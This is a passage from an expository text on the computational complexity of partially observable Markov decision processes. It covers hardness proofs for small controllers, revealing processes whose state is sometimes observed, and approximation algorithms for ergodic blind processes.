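The deterministic problems are in NP because an algorithm can check a proposed controller by solving its linear equations. Finding the best controller with a limited number of memory states is NP-hard even if the agent sees the environment's state, because a small controller may have too few memory states to choose a separate action for each environment state. Lusena and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the best memoryless value in polynomial time only if P = NP.

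Vlassis and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for randomised controllers, even when the agent observes nothing and must use the same action probabilities at every step. Their proof starts from a network in which every point has three neighbours, such as the corners and edges of a cube. Each point is both a state and an action that moves the process to that point. An action is penalised only if it leads to the current point or one of its neighbours.

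Apart from a constant, the expected cost is then the probability that two independent draws from the agent's distribution give the same corner or two neighbouring ones. An agent that always names the same corner has a cost of 1. Choosing among all eight corners at random lowers the cost to ½, since whatever the first draw is, four of the eight corners are either the same as it or next to it. Choosing at random among four corners with no edge between them lowers it to ¼, because the two draws can then only be the same corner or two that aren't neighbours.

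In general, the lowest cost is 1/k, where k is the size of the largest set of points in which no two are neighbours. Finding k is NP-hard.

The best probabilities can also be irrational. Suppose a process is equally likely to start in either of two states, with a cost of 1 per step in the first and 2 per step in the second. Each state has its own exit action, which leads to a state with no further costs, and the other action leaves the process where it is. At γ = 0.8, an agent that can't tell the states apart should choose the first state's exit action with probability (6√2 − 7)/4 ≈ 0.371.

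With n such states and costs c₁, …, cₙ, the lowest expected cost is proportional to (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)². Checking whether some controller reaches a target cost can require comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, and the two can be very close. For example, √3 + √20 + √23 exceeds 11 by only 0.000018. When Vlassis and colleagues wrote in 2012, nobody had proved that a modest number of decimal places is always enough to decide the comparison. Researchers conjectured that a polynomial-time method exists, but they had not shown even that the comparison is in NP. A proof that the controller problem is in NP would also have shown that the comparison is in NP.

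Some special cases are easy. For example, if every action's transition matrix is symmetric and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there, a deterministic controller is optimal, so the agent can try each action.

The problem becomes harder if a policy must have a short description but need not be a controller. A short program can distinguish exponentially many histories, so even computing its value is difficult. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that over a finite horizon, finding the best policy with a short description is complete for NP^PP, a class defined like NP except that checking a solution may also involve solving counting problems. This class lies between NP and PSPACE.

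### Processes that sometimes reveal their state

A process is revealing if, each time it enters a state, the agent learns that state with positive probability. The process with the object on the circle is revealing because the agent sees the object's exact position with probability q at every step.

Occasionally learning the exact state can make a large difference. In the waiting process, the agent can succeed with any probability below 1 but not with probability 1. If the process revealed its state even once in a hundred steps on average, the agent could succeed with probability 1 by waiting until it saw "ready" and then committing.

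Asadi and colleagues prove that this holds in general. In a revealing process, an optimal policy always exists, even for goals about what happens infinitely often. So if the agent can succeed with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, it can succeed with probability exactly 1. An algorithm can answer the questions in the table below in exponential time for these processes.

| Question | Any process | Revealing process |
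|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach a goal with probability 1? | exponential time | exponential time |
| Can it reach the goal with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1? | undecidable | exponential time |
| What is the best probability of reaching the goal, approximately? | undecidable | exponential time |
| The same three questions for goals about what happens infinitely often | undecidable | exponential time |
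| What is the best long-run average, approximately? | undecidable | exponential time |

The last row comes from the 2026 paper by Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie. Their algorithm tracks only the set of possible states, and there are finitely many such sets. It looks for regions of these sets in which the agent can remain forever.

Within a region, the best average does not depend on the exact starting belief. The proof compares two agents that start in the same region with different beliefs. One follows a good policy until the process reveals its state. The other waits until its own state is revealed, then steers to the same state as the first agent and copies it exactly from there. The delay has a computable bound, so its effect on the average shrinks at a known rate.

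The algorithm can then replace staying in a region forever with a single gamble. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent may stop whenever the process reveals its state and win with probability equal to the best average reward available in the region. This turns the average-reward problem into a problem of reaching a goal, which the earlier algorithm can approximate.

Exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie prove that the problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, even for a fixed error just below ½. By a classical theorem, some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The three researchers suggest applications to systems with unreliable sensors that report either the exact value or nothing.

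### Blind processes that forget their start

In a blind process, the agent never observes the state. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) calls such a process ergodic if, after enough steps, the probability of being in each state hardly depends on the starting state, whatever actions the agent took. The paper measures the remaining dependence by a number τ, which is 1 minus the overlap between transition rows. This is the same overlap that Kara and Yüksel use, but computed for a whole sequence of actions instead of a single one. If τ is 0, the starting state no longer has any effect on these probabilities.

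The blind machine with a one-in-three chance of wear is ergodic. A repair gives the same odds for the next state whether the machine was good or worn, so its τ is 0. Running the machine has a τ of 2/3. The τ of a sequence of actions is at most the product of the individual values, so after 12 steps τ is at most (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.008, whatever the operator did. The waiting process is not ergodic, because success and failure are both permanent.

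An algorithm can check whether a process is ergodic, because it only needs to examine action sequences up to a certain length. For ten states, that length is 28,501, so the check may still take too long to be practical.

For an ergodic process, the approximation algorithm picks a block length n for which τ is always at most ε. At the end of each block, it replaces the belief with one that depends only on the last n actions, by averaging over the possible starting states. This gives a fully observable process with finitely many states, whose best average reward is within 4ε of the original's if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With n = 12, the process for the machine has up to 17 million states and an error of at most about 0.03.

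The method does not extend easily to processes with observations, because two nearly identical beliefs may give different probabilities for the next observation, causing the two models to evolve differently. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie report that a 2026 paper extends the result to partially observable processes that satisfy a Doeblin condition, which requires the belief to reset with some minimum probability.

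Even for ergodic blind processes, no algorithm can always compare the best average exactly with a threshold. The proof again pays the agent ½ for every letter it writes to an automaton. A "restart" action replaces the check. It earns 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 if not, and sends the process back to the start. To make the process ergodic, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues add a small probability λ that each letter moves it to a neutral state, where restarting earns ½. Repeating a word w of n letters followed by a restart then has an average reward of

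½ + (1 − λ)ⁿ(P(w) − ½)/(n + 1).

This is above ½ exactly when the automaton accepts w with probability above ½.
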